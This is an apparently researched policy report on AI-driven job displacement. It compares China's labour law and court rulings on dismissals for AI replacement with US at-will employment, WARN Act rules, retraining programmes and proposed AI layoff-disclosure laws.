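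Cai disagrees with the leadership about welfare. The 2024 article called for a "Chinese-style welfare state", and the one in Study Times proposed a basic pension for every older person, regardless of contributions, and a gradual move from minimum wages to living wages. Cai reasoned that as AI spreads, officials will find it harder to say which skills would have protected someone's job, and therefore harder to decide who deserves support. The guidelines follow Cai much more closely on how companies should use AI than on welfare.

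### Spreading AI while keeping jobs

The "AI+" opinions combined targets for AI adoption with a request to limit job losses. Peng Wensheng, a former head of the research institute of the investment bank CICC, explained in a September 2026 essay why these aims can conflict. Companies earn a return on AI partly by saving on wages. If AI replaces few people, much of the current investment may be a bubble. If it replaces many, the investment pays off but unemployment rises. Peng added that AI can also create growth and jobs in other ways, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

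So far, Beijing has put adoption first. In March 2026, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, judged that adoption was "for now" a higher priority than acting early on displacement, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*. The October guidelines give displacement more weight, but adoption may still come first. In a Study Times article published after the guidelines, Pu Songtao, who heads a research centre at a state institute for the electronics industry, listed four ways to turn technical progress into jobs, starting with carrying out "AI+" and ending with training and social protection.

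Critics of steering worry that it hurts productivity. A company that keeps people whose work a machine could do more cheaply has higher costs than a competitor that lets them go, and if many companies do this, the economy grows more slowly. Sheehan thought China's dominance of manufacturing supply chains might give its companies more room to absorb such costs than they had 25 years ago, but was unsure.

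The Chinese economists reply that they do not want to hold AI back in general. In August 2026 Cai wrote that China should not hesitate over new technology for fear of its risks, and that it needs robots with AI to address labour shortages. Wei would restrain AI only where it replaces workers without a social benefit. Such limits should reduce productivity only slightly if officials choose well, though that depends on whether they can steer companies so precisely.

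China's ageing population makes the two aims easier to combine. 人民日报 (2026), the Party's main newspaper, reported that the number of people aged 16 to 59 has fallen since 2012, to 851 million in 2025. There were about 34 children and older people for every 100 people of working age in 2010, and 46 in 2024. Fewer workers have to support more dependants, so each must produce more, and AI can fill some jobs that nobody applies for.

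But the people AI displaces may be unable or unwilling to fill the remaining gaps. A graduate who wanted an office job, for example, may not have the skills or the desire to be a welder, even if factories need them. Cai wrote in Study Times that AI had begun to displace young people with only entry-level skills and older workers who struggle with the technology. Ageing also shrinks the workforce over decades, while a company can introduce an AI system in months.

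Official optimism may make such losses harder to see. Zhang Jie, who warned about speed, also told Beijing Daily that there was no need to exaggerate anxiety about AI, because China's system could balance innovation and jobs. The state-run Science and Technology Daily published a commentary arguing that anxiety about technology must be "controllable". If Beijing rewards calm, local officials have a reason to report fewer losses. The state also suspended its youth unemployment figures in 2023, which shows that it may withhold bad news.

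However, the state has not entirely hidden the problem. The statistics bureau published the 18.9 per cent figure, and the Party School's newspaper printed Cai's warning that AI's impact was already unfolding quietly and could suddenly become visible. At the 2026 Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, Cai described the effect on employment as highly uncertain and called for institutions to be in place before it is felt, Yicai Global reported.

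Some Chinese researchers doubt that steering AI will be enough to protect jobs. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, added AI's ability to learn by itself to a standard economic model of automation and found a worse outlook for employment. In such models, people who lose tasks to machines can find work in new ones, but AI that learns may soon take those over too. The economists proposed gradually shortening the legal working week to share out the remaining work.

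Cai has also become more pessimistic. In February 2026, according to Scanlon, Cai expected AI to soon match or exceed human intelligence and increasingly replace all human jobs. Cai's proposals included higher social spending, possibly a universal basic income, and subsidies for work such as the performing arts, where productivity hardly rises but people still want the service. If Cai's forecast is right, steering the adoption of AI can only delay job losses, and China will need the larger welfare state that its leaders have resisted.

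## When a Chinese employer replaces a worker with AI

The guidelines only encourage companies to prepare workers for displacement, but a company that ends an employment contract must still follow the Labour Contract Law, which took effect in 2008 (Chinese text in the CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*). The employer needs a reason that the law recognises, and the law does not list AI by name.

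### How an employer can lawfully end a contract

The easiest way to end the contract is by agreement with the worker, which Article 36 allows. If the employer proposed ending it, the employer must pay severance. The In-House Lawyer's *Mass termination of employees in China for business reasons* advises employers to decide before the talks whether they will dismiss people who refuse, and on what ground.

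Article 40 covers individual dismissals for reasons other than misconduct. Employers in the AI disputes relied on its third ground, which applies only if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed greatly, the change has made the contract impossible to perform, and the employer has tried and failed to agree on new terms with the worker. The employer must then give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages.

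Article 41 covers cuts of at least 20 people, or of fewer if they make up at least 10 per cent of the staff. The employer must explain the situation to the trade union or all employees 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities, but it does not need the authorities' approval. The permitted grounds include bankruptcy reorganisation, serious business difficulties and "major technological innovation". An employer relying on the last ground can cut staff only if it still needs to after changing employees' contracts.

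An employer cannot use either article to dismiss certain workers, including pregnant employees and people with 15 years' service who are less than five years from retirement.

Article 47 sets severance at one month's pay for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's pay. For people who earn more than three times the local average wage, monthly pay is capped at three times that average and service at 12 years. If the dismissal was unlawful, the worker can take double severance under Article 87 or, if the contract can still continue, demand the job back.

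### AI as a "major technological innovation"

In the four main published cases, the employers relied on Article 40, so the rulings did not settle whether AI can justify a mass layoff under Article 41. *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, therefore goes too far in reporting that Chinese judges had repeatedly ruled that replacing workers with AI does not justify mass layoffs.

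Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argued in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), an article in Workers' Daily (工人日报), that replacing workers with AI is essentially a technological innovation. The law lists major technological innovation among the grounds for a layoff, so in Shen's view it cannot also be a change in objective circumstances under Article 40.

Under this reading, a company with 300 employees may have a ground for dismissal if it replaces 20 clerks with AI, but not if it replaces only one. Splitting a large cut into small batches would therefore not help the employer, because the employer could no longer rely on the only article that mentions technology.

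Few employers have tried Article 41 for this purpose. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told 工人日报 that the standards are unclear, the procedure is strict and the costs are high. According to figures CBL Translations took from Chinese legal databases, employers cited major operating difficulties in half of layoff disputes and changed economic conditions in another 40 per cent, but seldom cited technology. The law does not define "major", so a company that only subscribes to AI agents might struggle to argue that this is a major innovation, even if it no longer needs two-fifths of its staff.

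### The Beijing map-data case

Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and abolished Liu's department. It dismissed him at the end of the year. Liu won in arbitration, the compulsory first stage of a Chinese labour dispute, and two courts reached the same result, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

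The arbitrators applied local guidance from April 2024, under which a change in objective circumstances must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. Natural disasters qualify, as do policy changes that force a company to move or close. The company chose to adopt AI, so it could not pass the normal risks of new technology on to Liu. It also failed to prove that it had consulted him about changing his contract.

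LeoDex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* reports an award of 791,815 yuan. LeoDex is a minor news site, but the figure is plausible because it is close to double severance for 15 and a half years' service at 25,000 yuan a month.

Qi Bin, a partner at the law firm Shanghai Pacific Legal, questioned whether anyone signing such contracts could have foreseen AI's effect on jobs, as Zhang Yushuo (2025) reported in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal*. The objection is fair in Liu's case, since few employers in 2009 expected software to do his job. But Beijing's test also requires that the employer could not control the change, and the company chose when and how to adopt AI.

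### The Hangzhou ruling

The case that drew worldwide attention in spring 2026 came from Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry. A worker named Zhou had joined a technology company in November 2022 to check the output of AI models, for 25,000 yuan a month. When the models took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the company offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, but Zhou went to arbitration for more and won.

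The company lost in a district court and again in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026. The judges held that AI replacement was not comparable to a relocation or a merger, the usual examples of a major change, and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. They also considered the company's offer of a 40 per cent pay cut unreasonable. That finding matters to employers that would rather demote workers than dismiss them, although the court did not say how large a cut would be acceptable.

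The court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, China Daily reported. Under the statutory formula, less than three years' service at 25,000 yuan a month gives at most 75,000 yuan in severance, or 150,000 when doubled. Bonuses or earlier service with a related company might account for the difference.

### Similar rulings in Guangzhou and Yantai

A technology company in Guangzhou introduced AI drawing software and then eliminated the job of Wei, a graphic designer who had worked there for more than three years. It paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice. The arbitrators sided with the company, but a district court awarded Wei another 35,000 yuan, and the city's intermediate court upheld the award.

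The company had created a new post for designers who handle whole projects. It claimed to have offered Wei this job orally but could not prove it, and Wei said he would have accepted. The claim hurt the company's case because it showed that the company still needed designers. The judges also noted that the company had not trained Wei to work with AI, 中国青年报 reported.

Chen Shiyuan, the judge in charge of the appeal, did not rule out that AI could count as a major change in some cases. Chen told 工人日报 that courts must ask whether replacement in the particular industry and job has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The old job must also have disappeared permanently, with no realistic way to keep the worker through training or a transfer. An employer whose whole industry had switched to AI within a year might meet the first condition but still fail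 the second if it could have retrained the worker.

A court in Yantai made a similar ruling in November 2026, the local news site 水母网 reported. Kang, a company cashier since 2015, lost the job after the company decided to automate its finance system. The company judged Kang unfit for its other vacancies before talks began, then said it would not pursue a transfer. The court ordered the company to pay 78,000 yuan on top of the severance Kang had already received.

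The Yantai judges examined whether automation had made Kang's job unnecessary. The company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had reached the decision, but not that the new system required it to abolish the post. Other employees in the finance department were still working as before.

All four employers also failed to properly offer the workers other jobs. Each either could not prove it had made an offer, made an unreasonable one, or discussed only the terms of departure. A company that trained its staff and offered them comparable jobs would have a better case, but it would still have to show that adopting AI was a major change in objective circumstances.

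Lawyers disagree about whether the statute needs amending. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, told 中国青年报 that the existing rules cover these disputes and courts only need to apply them to new technology. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral student in law, thought the rules were a poor fit and wanted the law to explicitly require companies to find new work for displaced employees.

### How much weight the published cases carry

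Unlike courts in England or the United States, Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier rulings. The Supreme People's Court selects "guiding cases" that lower courts should refer to in similar disputes. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case as a "typical" one, a weaker category that shows judges and employers what the authorities consider correct. Beijing's 2024 guidance applies only in that city.

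The case may still have a strong influence. Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, told the New York Times that workers had become far more willing to assert their rights since the case became public. Judges in other cities have used much the same reasoning, and a company's lawyers would now have to explain why their case is different.

However, these cases do not show how often workers win. Courts and labour bureaus choose which disputes to publicise, and they have little reason to choose one in which the worker lost outright. Wei's defeat in arbitration, for example, is known only because he later sued and won.

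### Dismissing 120 of 300 employees

Moving 120 jobs at the customer-service centre to AI agents would exceed both thresholds in Article 41. The company would first have to look for other work for the employees and offer to change their contracts. The law sets no minimum length for talks about these changes.

Suppose the company finishes them in February 2027 and still wants to dismiss all 120 people. If it briefs the union or the whole staff on 1 March, the first dismissals can take effect on 31 March, provided it has listened to their views and reported its plan to the labour authorities. It must keep anyone with special protection. Among the rest, it must give priority to keeping employees with open-ended or longer contracts and sole earners with children or elderly relatives to support. The company may also choose to add a buffer period, which could lengthen this timetable.

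The company pays severance when each worker hands over their duties, and it has 15 days to transfer their personnel and social insurance records. If it hires again before the end of September, it must notify the people it dismissed and prefer them to equally qualified applicants.

| How the contract ends | Pay for five years' service |
|---|---|
| Agreement proposed by the employer | 5 months, plus anything the worker negotiates |
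| Lawful dismissal under Article 40 | 5 months, plus 1 if the employer gives no notice |
| Lawful layoff under Article 41 | 5 months |
| Unlawful dismissal | 10 months, or the job back if the contract can continue |

A lawful layoff would cost the company 600 months of pay in total, and an unlawful one up to 1,200. If the average wage is 6,000 yuan a month, that is 3.6 million or 7.2 million yuan. But the company would also save 120 wages every month, so even if every worker sued and won, it would recover the compensation in ten months, excluding legal fees and the cost of the AI system. Double severance strongly deters a company from dismissing someone with 15 years' service, like Liu, but only weakly deters it from dismissing recent recruits.

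### Weak enforcement and pressure to leave

Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing in Munich, considered China's rules to some extent more protective than those in Germany or the United States. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, said that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its laws rigorously. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* quotes both. Their views are compatible because Li was assessing the rules and Friedman their enforcement. *An Urge to Protect is not Enough* (Miao, 2009) argued a year after the law took effect that the government could hardly enforce it.

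Most of the burden of challenging a dismissal falls on the worker. Labour officials can order an employer to pay overdue severance, and to pay 50 to 100 per cent more if it misses the deadline. But a worker who disputes the dismissal has to go to arbitration and often to court. 中国青年报 reported that Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year. A worker who needs money for rent may prefer to settle for a smaller sum immediately.

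Unions, which must belong to the Party-led federation, cannot block a dismissal. An employer must tell the union its reasons in advance, consider any objection and reply in writing. In Kang's case, the company's union objected that the employer had not consulted Kang properly. The company dismissed Kang anyway, and the objection helped only later, as evidence in court.

Many disputes never reach that stage because the worker agrees to leave. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reports that Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. A company can skip the 30-day procedure for cuts on this scale if every worker signs an agreement. An employee who resigns without one usually gets no severance, so employers have a reason to make the job unpleasant.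 The Yantai court warned companies not to use transfers to force people out.

Employers can also avoid mentioning AI. Zhang Ying noted that when a company cites poor performance or reorganisation, courts mainly examine whether it followed the correct procedure. An employer can also let a fixed-term contract expire, which it does not need to justify. It then owes ordinary severance unless the worker turned down a renewal on the same or better terms. This works best with newer staff, because employees who have completed two consecutive fixed-term contracts can generally ask for an open-ended one.

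### Workers with little or no protection

Dismissal law does not help applicants who lose an opening to a hiring freeze. A company can also end a part-time worker's contract at any time without severance. Part-time workers are those who average no more than four hours a day and work at most 24 hours a week for one employer.

Agency workers have more protection than that, but mainly against the agency, which is their legal employer. The agency must give them contracts of at least two years and pay them the local minimum wage when they have no assignment, so a company that replaces them with AI can leave much of the cost to the agency. The law limits agency work to temporary, auxiliary or substitute posts, and Chambers' *Employment 2024* (2024) puts the general limit at 10 per cent of a company's workforce. The customer-service centre therefore could not staff all 120 posts this way.

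Gig workers are often outside the law because it covers only people in a recognised employment relationship. The Star reported that more than 200 million workers had been pushed into low-paid gig jobs. For freelancers, displacement may mean lower rates, which are not a dismissal. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu who also helps train a translation model, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half in recent years.

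### Who can draw unemployment insurance

Official unemployment insurance figures count the people covered, so they do not show how many unemployed people receive benefits. The contribution requirement excludes new graduates and many freelancers.

If the customer-service centre persuades a worker to sign a resignation letter, the job loss may count as voluntary, and the worker may lose both severance and unemployment benefit. The worker keeps both by instead signing an agreement which records that the employer proposed ending the contract.

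Under the Social Insurance Law, people with one to five years of contributions can draw benefits for up to 12 months, and those with at least five but less than ten years for up to 18 months. The insurance fund also pays their basic health insurance contributions during this time, 新京报 explained. Workers can receive these benefits as well as severance, so someone with five years' service could receive five months' pay from the company and then up to 18 months of benefits from the fund.

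## The United States: rapid adoption, training and disputed disclosure rules

Chinese workers who lost their jobs to AI won in court because their employers could not show a legally valid reason for dismissing them. Most American employers don't need a reason to dismiss someone, so a similar lawsuit there would usually fail. Americans disagree about what, if anything, to add to these lighter rules. The Trump administration wants companies to adopt AI quickly while the government trains workers and measures the effects. Some members of Congress from both parties, and lawmakers in states such as New York and California, want employers to disclose when AI eliminates jobs. A few also want longer notice of layoffs, new taxes or a shorter working week.

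### Employment at will

In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, meaning either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none. An employer can replace a clerk with an AI system at a day's notice, without offering severance, another job or retraining unless a contract requires it. Montana employers need good cause to dismiss someone after a probationary period, but a legitimate business reason counts, and automation would probably qualify.

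The main exceptions concern why an employer picks a particular person. Federal law forbids dismissal on grounds including race, sex, religion, disability and being 40 or older. A company may replace half a department with AI, but it may not use the change as a pretext for dismissing older staff. Union contracts often require a valid reason for dismissal, and a unionised employer usually has to bargain over the effects of job cuts. Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union.

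Many larger companies pay severance anyway, typically in exchange for a promise not to sue. When an employer offers such a deal to a group of workers, federal law gives those aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider it. The employer must also tell them the job titles and ages of the people it chose to lay off and of those it kept.

Defenders of at-will employment argue that employers hire more readily when they can dismiss workers cheaply. At-will employment also weakens one motive for freezing hiring instead of laying people off, since employers would save little severance by doing so.

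### The WARN Act of 1988

The main federal limit on sudden job cuts is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which Congress passed in 1988 after a decade of factory closures. It requires employers to notify workers or their union, the state's unit for displaced workers, and the head of the local government in writing at least 60 days before a plant closing or mass layoff.

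The act applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. A part-timer is anyone who averages under 20 hours a week or has worked for the employer for less than 6 of the past 12 months. The act also applies to employers with at least 100 employees including part-timers, if together they work at least 4,000 hours a week, excluding overtime.

A mass layoff occurs when at least 50 full-time workers at one site, making up at least 33 per cent of its full-time staff, lose their jobs within 30 days. The percentage requirement does not apply if 500 or more lose their jobs. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a distinct operating unit within it, that eliminates at least 50 full-time jobs, whatever their share of the staff. Smaller groups dismissed within 90 days count together unless the employer can show that the cuts had separate causes.

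A layoff of more than six months counts as a job loss, as does cutting someone's hours by more than half for six months. A pay cut does not count.

Employers can give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. The first is when a struggling company closes a site after seeking money or business that could have kept it open, if a warning would have prevented the company from getting it. The other two are business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen, and natural disasters. Even then, the employer must give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice is short. A company that spent months testing AI agents would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the resulting layoffs.

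An employer that violates the act owes each worker back pay and benefits for each day of notice it failed to give, up to 60 days but no more than half the number of days the person worked there. It may also owe up to 500 dollars a day for failing to notify the local government, unless it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks. The Labor Department does not enforce the act, so workers have to sue in federal court, and the court cannot stop the layoff.

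The act does not require consultation, official approval or a search for other posts. Its 60-day notice period is twice what Chinese employers must allow for a large layoff, but Chinese employers also need a lawful ground and must pay severance. In the federal notice, US employers must include the date and whether the cut is permanent, but they do not have to give the reason, so the notices do not show how many layoffs involve AI.

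### Unemployment insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program that employers fund through a payroll tax. People qualify if they earned enough over roughly the previous year, lost their job through no fault of their own and are looking for work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks and replace about half of the worker's previous wage, up to a maximum.

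The maximum unemployment benefit varies widely by state. New York raised its limit to 869 dollars a week in October 2025, while Florida pays at most 275 dollars a week, for as few as 12 weeks. Extra weeks become available when a state's unemployment rate is high and rising, but job losses concentrated in one occupation might barely move that rate. As in China, graduates who have never found a first job normally receive no benefits.

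Displaced workers can also seek help with job searches and training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Help may begin before the job ends, because a person who has received a layoff notice can count as displaced. But the programme has a limited budget, and eligible people are not entitled to training. Workers who lost their jobs to imports used to have a more generous scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which could pay them an income during long courses. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, and Congress never created a similar scheme for workers displaced by automation.

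### The administration's case for speed

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats AI as something that will mostly complement workers. On this view, companies that use AI well produce more, sell more and have reason to hire. Data centres and power plants also need electricians and heating engineers, and the plan proposes training more of them. If American companies hold back on AI while foreign ones do not, the United States could lose the industry and still face foreign competition.

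Keith Sonderling, then the deputy secretary of labor, made a similar argument in the Department of Labor's *One year of delivering for the American worker*. He wrote that the country had to lead the world in AI for workers to get the full benefit of the technology, and that this starts with helping them understand and use it.

For workers, the plan proposed that the Treasury confirm when employers can pay for AI courses tax-free, and that the Labor Department use its discretionary money to quickly retrain people displaced by AI. Statistical agencies were to study AI's effects using data they already collect. As *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* notes, the plan also directed the Labor Department to set up a research hub for a sustained federal study of AI's effects on workers and the labour market.

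The training programme has advanced further than the hub. The department released an AI Literacy Framework in February 2026, which gives training providers a common outline of what workers should learn, such as how to direct an AI system and check its output. In April the Department of Labor (2026) agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on AI skills, help for people changing jobs and labour market research. The department is also expanding AI-related apprenticeships.

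Sonderling also cited China's example, telling a Senate committee in July that Chinese children begin learning about AI as early as second grade, at about age seven, and that the United States had no comparable national strategy. Bordoloi (2026) reported that the Labor Department was developing a curriculum with the education department and the science foundation.

In late July the Labor Department was still preparing to launch the AI workforce hub, a year after the Action Plan. An official quoted in April in FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) had expected it to open to the public in "the coming months". According to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*, the hub will also contain the literacy framework and other training material, so it has become partly a website for employers and teachers.

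The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. They include LinkedIn, Indeed and the labour-data company Lightcast, whose records can reveal a fall in job adverts within weeks, sooner than official surveys can. But the list also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which profit from selling AI or the equipment to run it, and no trade union. Partners can choose what they share, so they may withhold data that reflects badly on them.

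The administration has a reasonable argument for measuring AI's effects on work before imposing restrictions. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from a research institute on AI governance, warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without help. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), experts expect most people to keep their jobs but do different tasks. If they are right, a rule written for mass unemployment would be a poor fit.

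Data on AI job losses helps displaced workers only if the government acts on it. The Action Plan sets no threshold at which bad figures would trigger longer benefits or more training money, so Congress or the department would have to decide on these during a crisis. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that policymakers should help workers now even though the scale of AI job losses is uncertain. Improving unemployment insurance is a good way to do this, because it costs little if the layoffs never come.

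AI literacy courses are less widely useful than the administration suggests. They suit an accountant who needs to supervise an AI system that their employer has bought. A customer-service worker replaced by AI agents needs a different occupation, and learning to write better chatbot instructions may not lead to one. The growth argument, like Cai Fang's, depends on customers buying the extra output. It also fails if AI can do the additional work.

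The federal approach to displaced workers changed little in the autumn of 2026. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition. The next day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that keeps the term "AI" in his state. On 2 December a private task force run by NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published 19 recommendations, including better labour data and support for workers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the task force wanted governments, companies and others to act on them, ideally within 12 to 24 months. Both organisations are founding partners of the federal hub, but their recommendations are not binding.

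### Reporting AI layoffs to the government

Supporters of disclosure rules agree with the administration that the data are poor, but they doubt that voluntary reporting will produce good data. A California Assembly analysis found that policymakers lacked reliable information on when and where AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, and that existing layoff notices did not have to identify AI as the cause.

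In Congress the main proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report four numbers within 30 days of the end of each quarter:

- people laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their work;
- people hired substantially because of AI;
- posts occupied in the previous quarter that the employer has decided not to fill because of AI;
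- people in retraining because of AI.

The Labor Department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter. It would also have 180 days to decide which private companies must report, considering their size and importance to employment. The bill has no penalty for a company that reports late, inaccurately or not at all.

Counting unfilled posts is the bill's best feature, because it would show some hiring freezes. But the definition covers only posts that someone has held. It includes the job of a retired clerk whose work is taken over by AI, but not 50 new posts that a growing company would have created if it hadn't used AI.

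Answers also depend on the word "substantially", which the bill does not define. If a bank closes a department after sales fall, AI improves and a cheaper office opens abroad, two honest managers could disagree about whether AI was substantially responsible. Companies can also easily give dishonest answers. One that fears bad publicity can blame the economy, and one that wants to impress investors can credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. GovAI's brief questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Even so, reports from the same companies could reveal a change over time, provided the companies do not change how they answer.

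Hawley supported the bill because he feared very large job losses, saying experts project that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). But the bill makes sense without that forecast, and Warner presented it mainly as a way to find out what is happening to jobs.

Warner has also proposed a voluntary version with Ted Budd, a Republican. Under their *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), AI providers and large customers could send the Labor Department combined data on the use of AI at work. AI providers can see how people use their systems, which an employer's layoff figures do not show. As with the hub, the weakness is that companies can choose not to take part.

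GovAI counted six bills on AI and the labour market in the year to 15 March 2026. The bills dealt mostly with data and training, and GovAI doubted that the proposed pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly. Republicans and Democrats can agree more easily on collecting data about layoffs than on funding a response to them.

### New York's question and California's longer list

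New York was the first state to ask employers about AI on layoff notices. Since March 2025, its labour department has asked whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology, such as AI or robotics. Hardly any employer answered yes in the first year.

California has gone further with SB 951, which its legislature passed on 31 August 2026 and Newsom signed on 30 September. The law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or another automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its layoff notice and give the number, occupation and location of the jobs the technology is replacing, the tasks it will automate and the type of system involved. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

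The bill was originally much stronger. A March draft required 90 days' notice, barred employers from dismissing affected workers during that time, and required employers to tell the authorities about AI-related disruption to hiring (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). By May, the notice period was 60 days, but workers would have had the first chance to bid for other posts and could have sued (California Senate, 2026). Legislators removed all of this before the final vote, leaving the state's existing 60 days and the extra information. GovBuddy's summary still describes the 90-day version above the enacted text, so readers can easily mistake the draft for the law.

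The law now addresses hiring freezes only by requiring a study. California's employment department must report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and it may recommend a public notice when a company permanently stops hiring for an occupation because of AI.

Employers objected even to the weaker version. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* complained of burdensome duties for job cuts "allegedly related" to technology. The added burden of the final law looks modest, because the employer already has to write a notice and knows which jobs it is cutting. The Farm Bureau's doubt about whether technology caused the cuts is fairer. An employer that must describe its AI system in public may decide that the system was not a substantial cause, and officials would find that hard to disprove.

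The unions that sponsored the bill see it as a start. In the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state union federation, said the new laws showed the country how to put guardrails on AI at work. Another of these laws, SB 947, forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, but a human manager can still decide to replace a whole department with AI.

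| Measure | Duty | Who must comply | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Warner's bill | Quarterly report on AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining | Listed companies, federal agencies and some private companies | None stated | Senate bill sent to committee in November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| Warner and Budd's bill | None; companies may report data | Companies that volunteer | None for staying out | Proposed in April 2026; not law |
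| New York's AI question | Say on a layoff notice whether automation was a reason | Employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state, for cuts of at least 25 people that affect a third of the site, or of 250 | None specific to the question; up to 500 dollars a day for failing to give notice | In use since March 2025 |
| California's SB 951 | Add details of the technology and the jobs to a layoff notice | Sites with 75 or more staff that lay off at least 50 within 30 days | None specific to the details; up to 500 dollars a day for failing to give notice | Signed in September 2026; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
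| Sanders's 32-hour week | Pay overtime after 32 hours without cutting weekly pay | Employers of workers covered by federal overtime law | Existing remedies for unpaid overtime | 2024 bill lapsed in January 2025 |

The Senate bill by Hawley and Warner, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, has not moved beyond committee, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

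### Making AI companies pay and shortening the week

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the AI industry to pay for the transition. His office's collection of endorsements for the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describes a tax on large technology companies and an AI Horizon Fund to support training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. The Teamsters union, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Erika McEntarfer back the bill. Donald Trump dismissed McEntarfer as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. His administration promises to measure AI's effects, but her dismissal makes it harder to persuade opponents that it will accept unwelcome figures.

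Kelly's bill specifies a new source of money for displaced workers, which the Chinese guidelines do not. Its supporters think those who profit from displacement should pay for its effects. But the companies selling AI are often not the ones cutting jobs, and a tax on the sellers falls as heavily on a hospital that uses AI to shorten waiting times as on a call centre that uses it to halve its staff.

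Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants workers to receive the gains from AI as free time. His Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in March 2024, would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting weekly pay to compensate. If AI lets five people do five days' work in four, all five could keep their jobs and their income.

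A four-day week would offset the gains from AI where it has raised everyone's output by a quarter. In a restaurant kitchen or a nursing home, where AI may have raised output very little, the employer would have to pay overtime or hire more people. At the customer-service centre, the gains may be much larger than a quarter, so a four-day week would save only some of the jobs.

In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate labour committee published a report in which they proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, and company shares and board seats for employees. They estimated that AI and automation could eliminate almost 100 million American jobs in ten years, but the figure is weak evidence because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk.

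A better argument for a robot tax than that estimate is that the tax system slightly favours replacing workers. An employer pays 7.65 per cent in federal payroll tax on most wages, or almost 3,200 dollars a year for someone who earns 41,600 dollars, and nothing comparable on a subscription to AI agents. But legislators would have to define what they are taxing. A company may need fewer people to answer the telephone because it has bought AI agents or because it has improved its website.

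### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome rules. The order also called for a federal law to replace many state AI laws. It suggested exceptions for subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI, but did not name employment. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so any change has to come from Congress or the courts.

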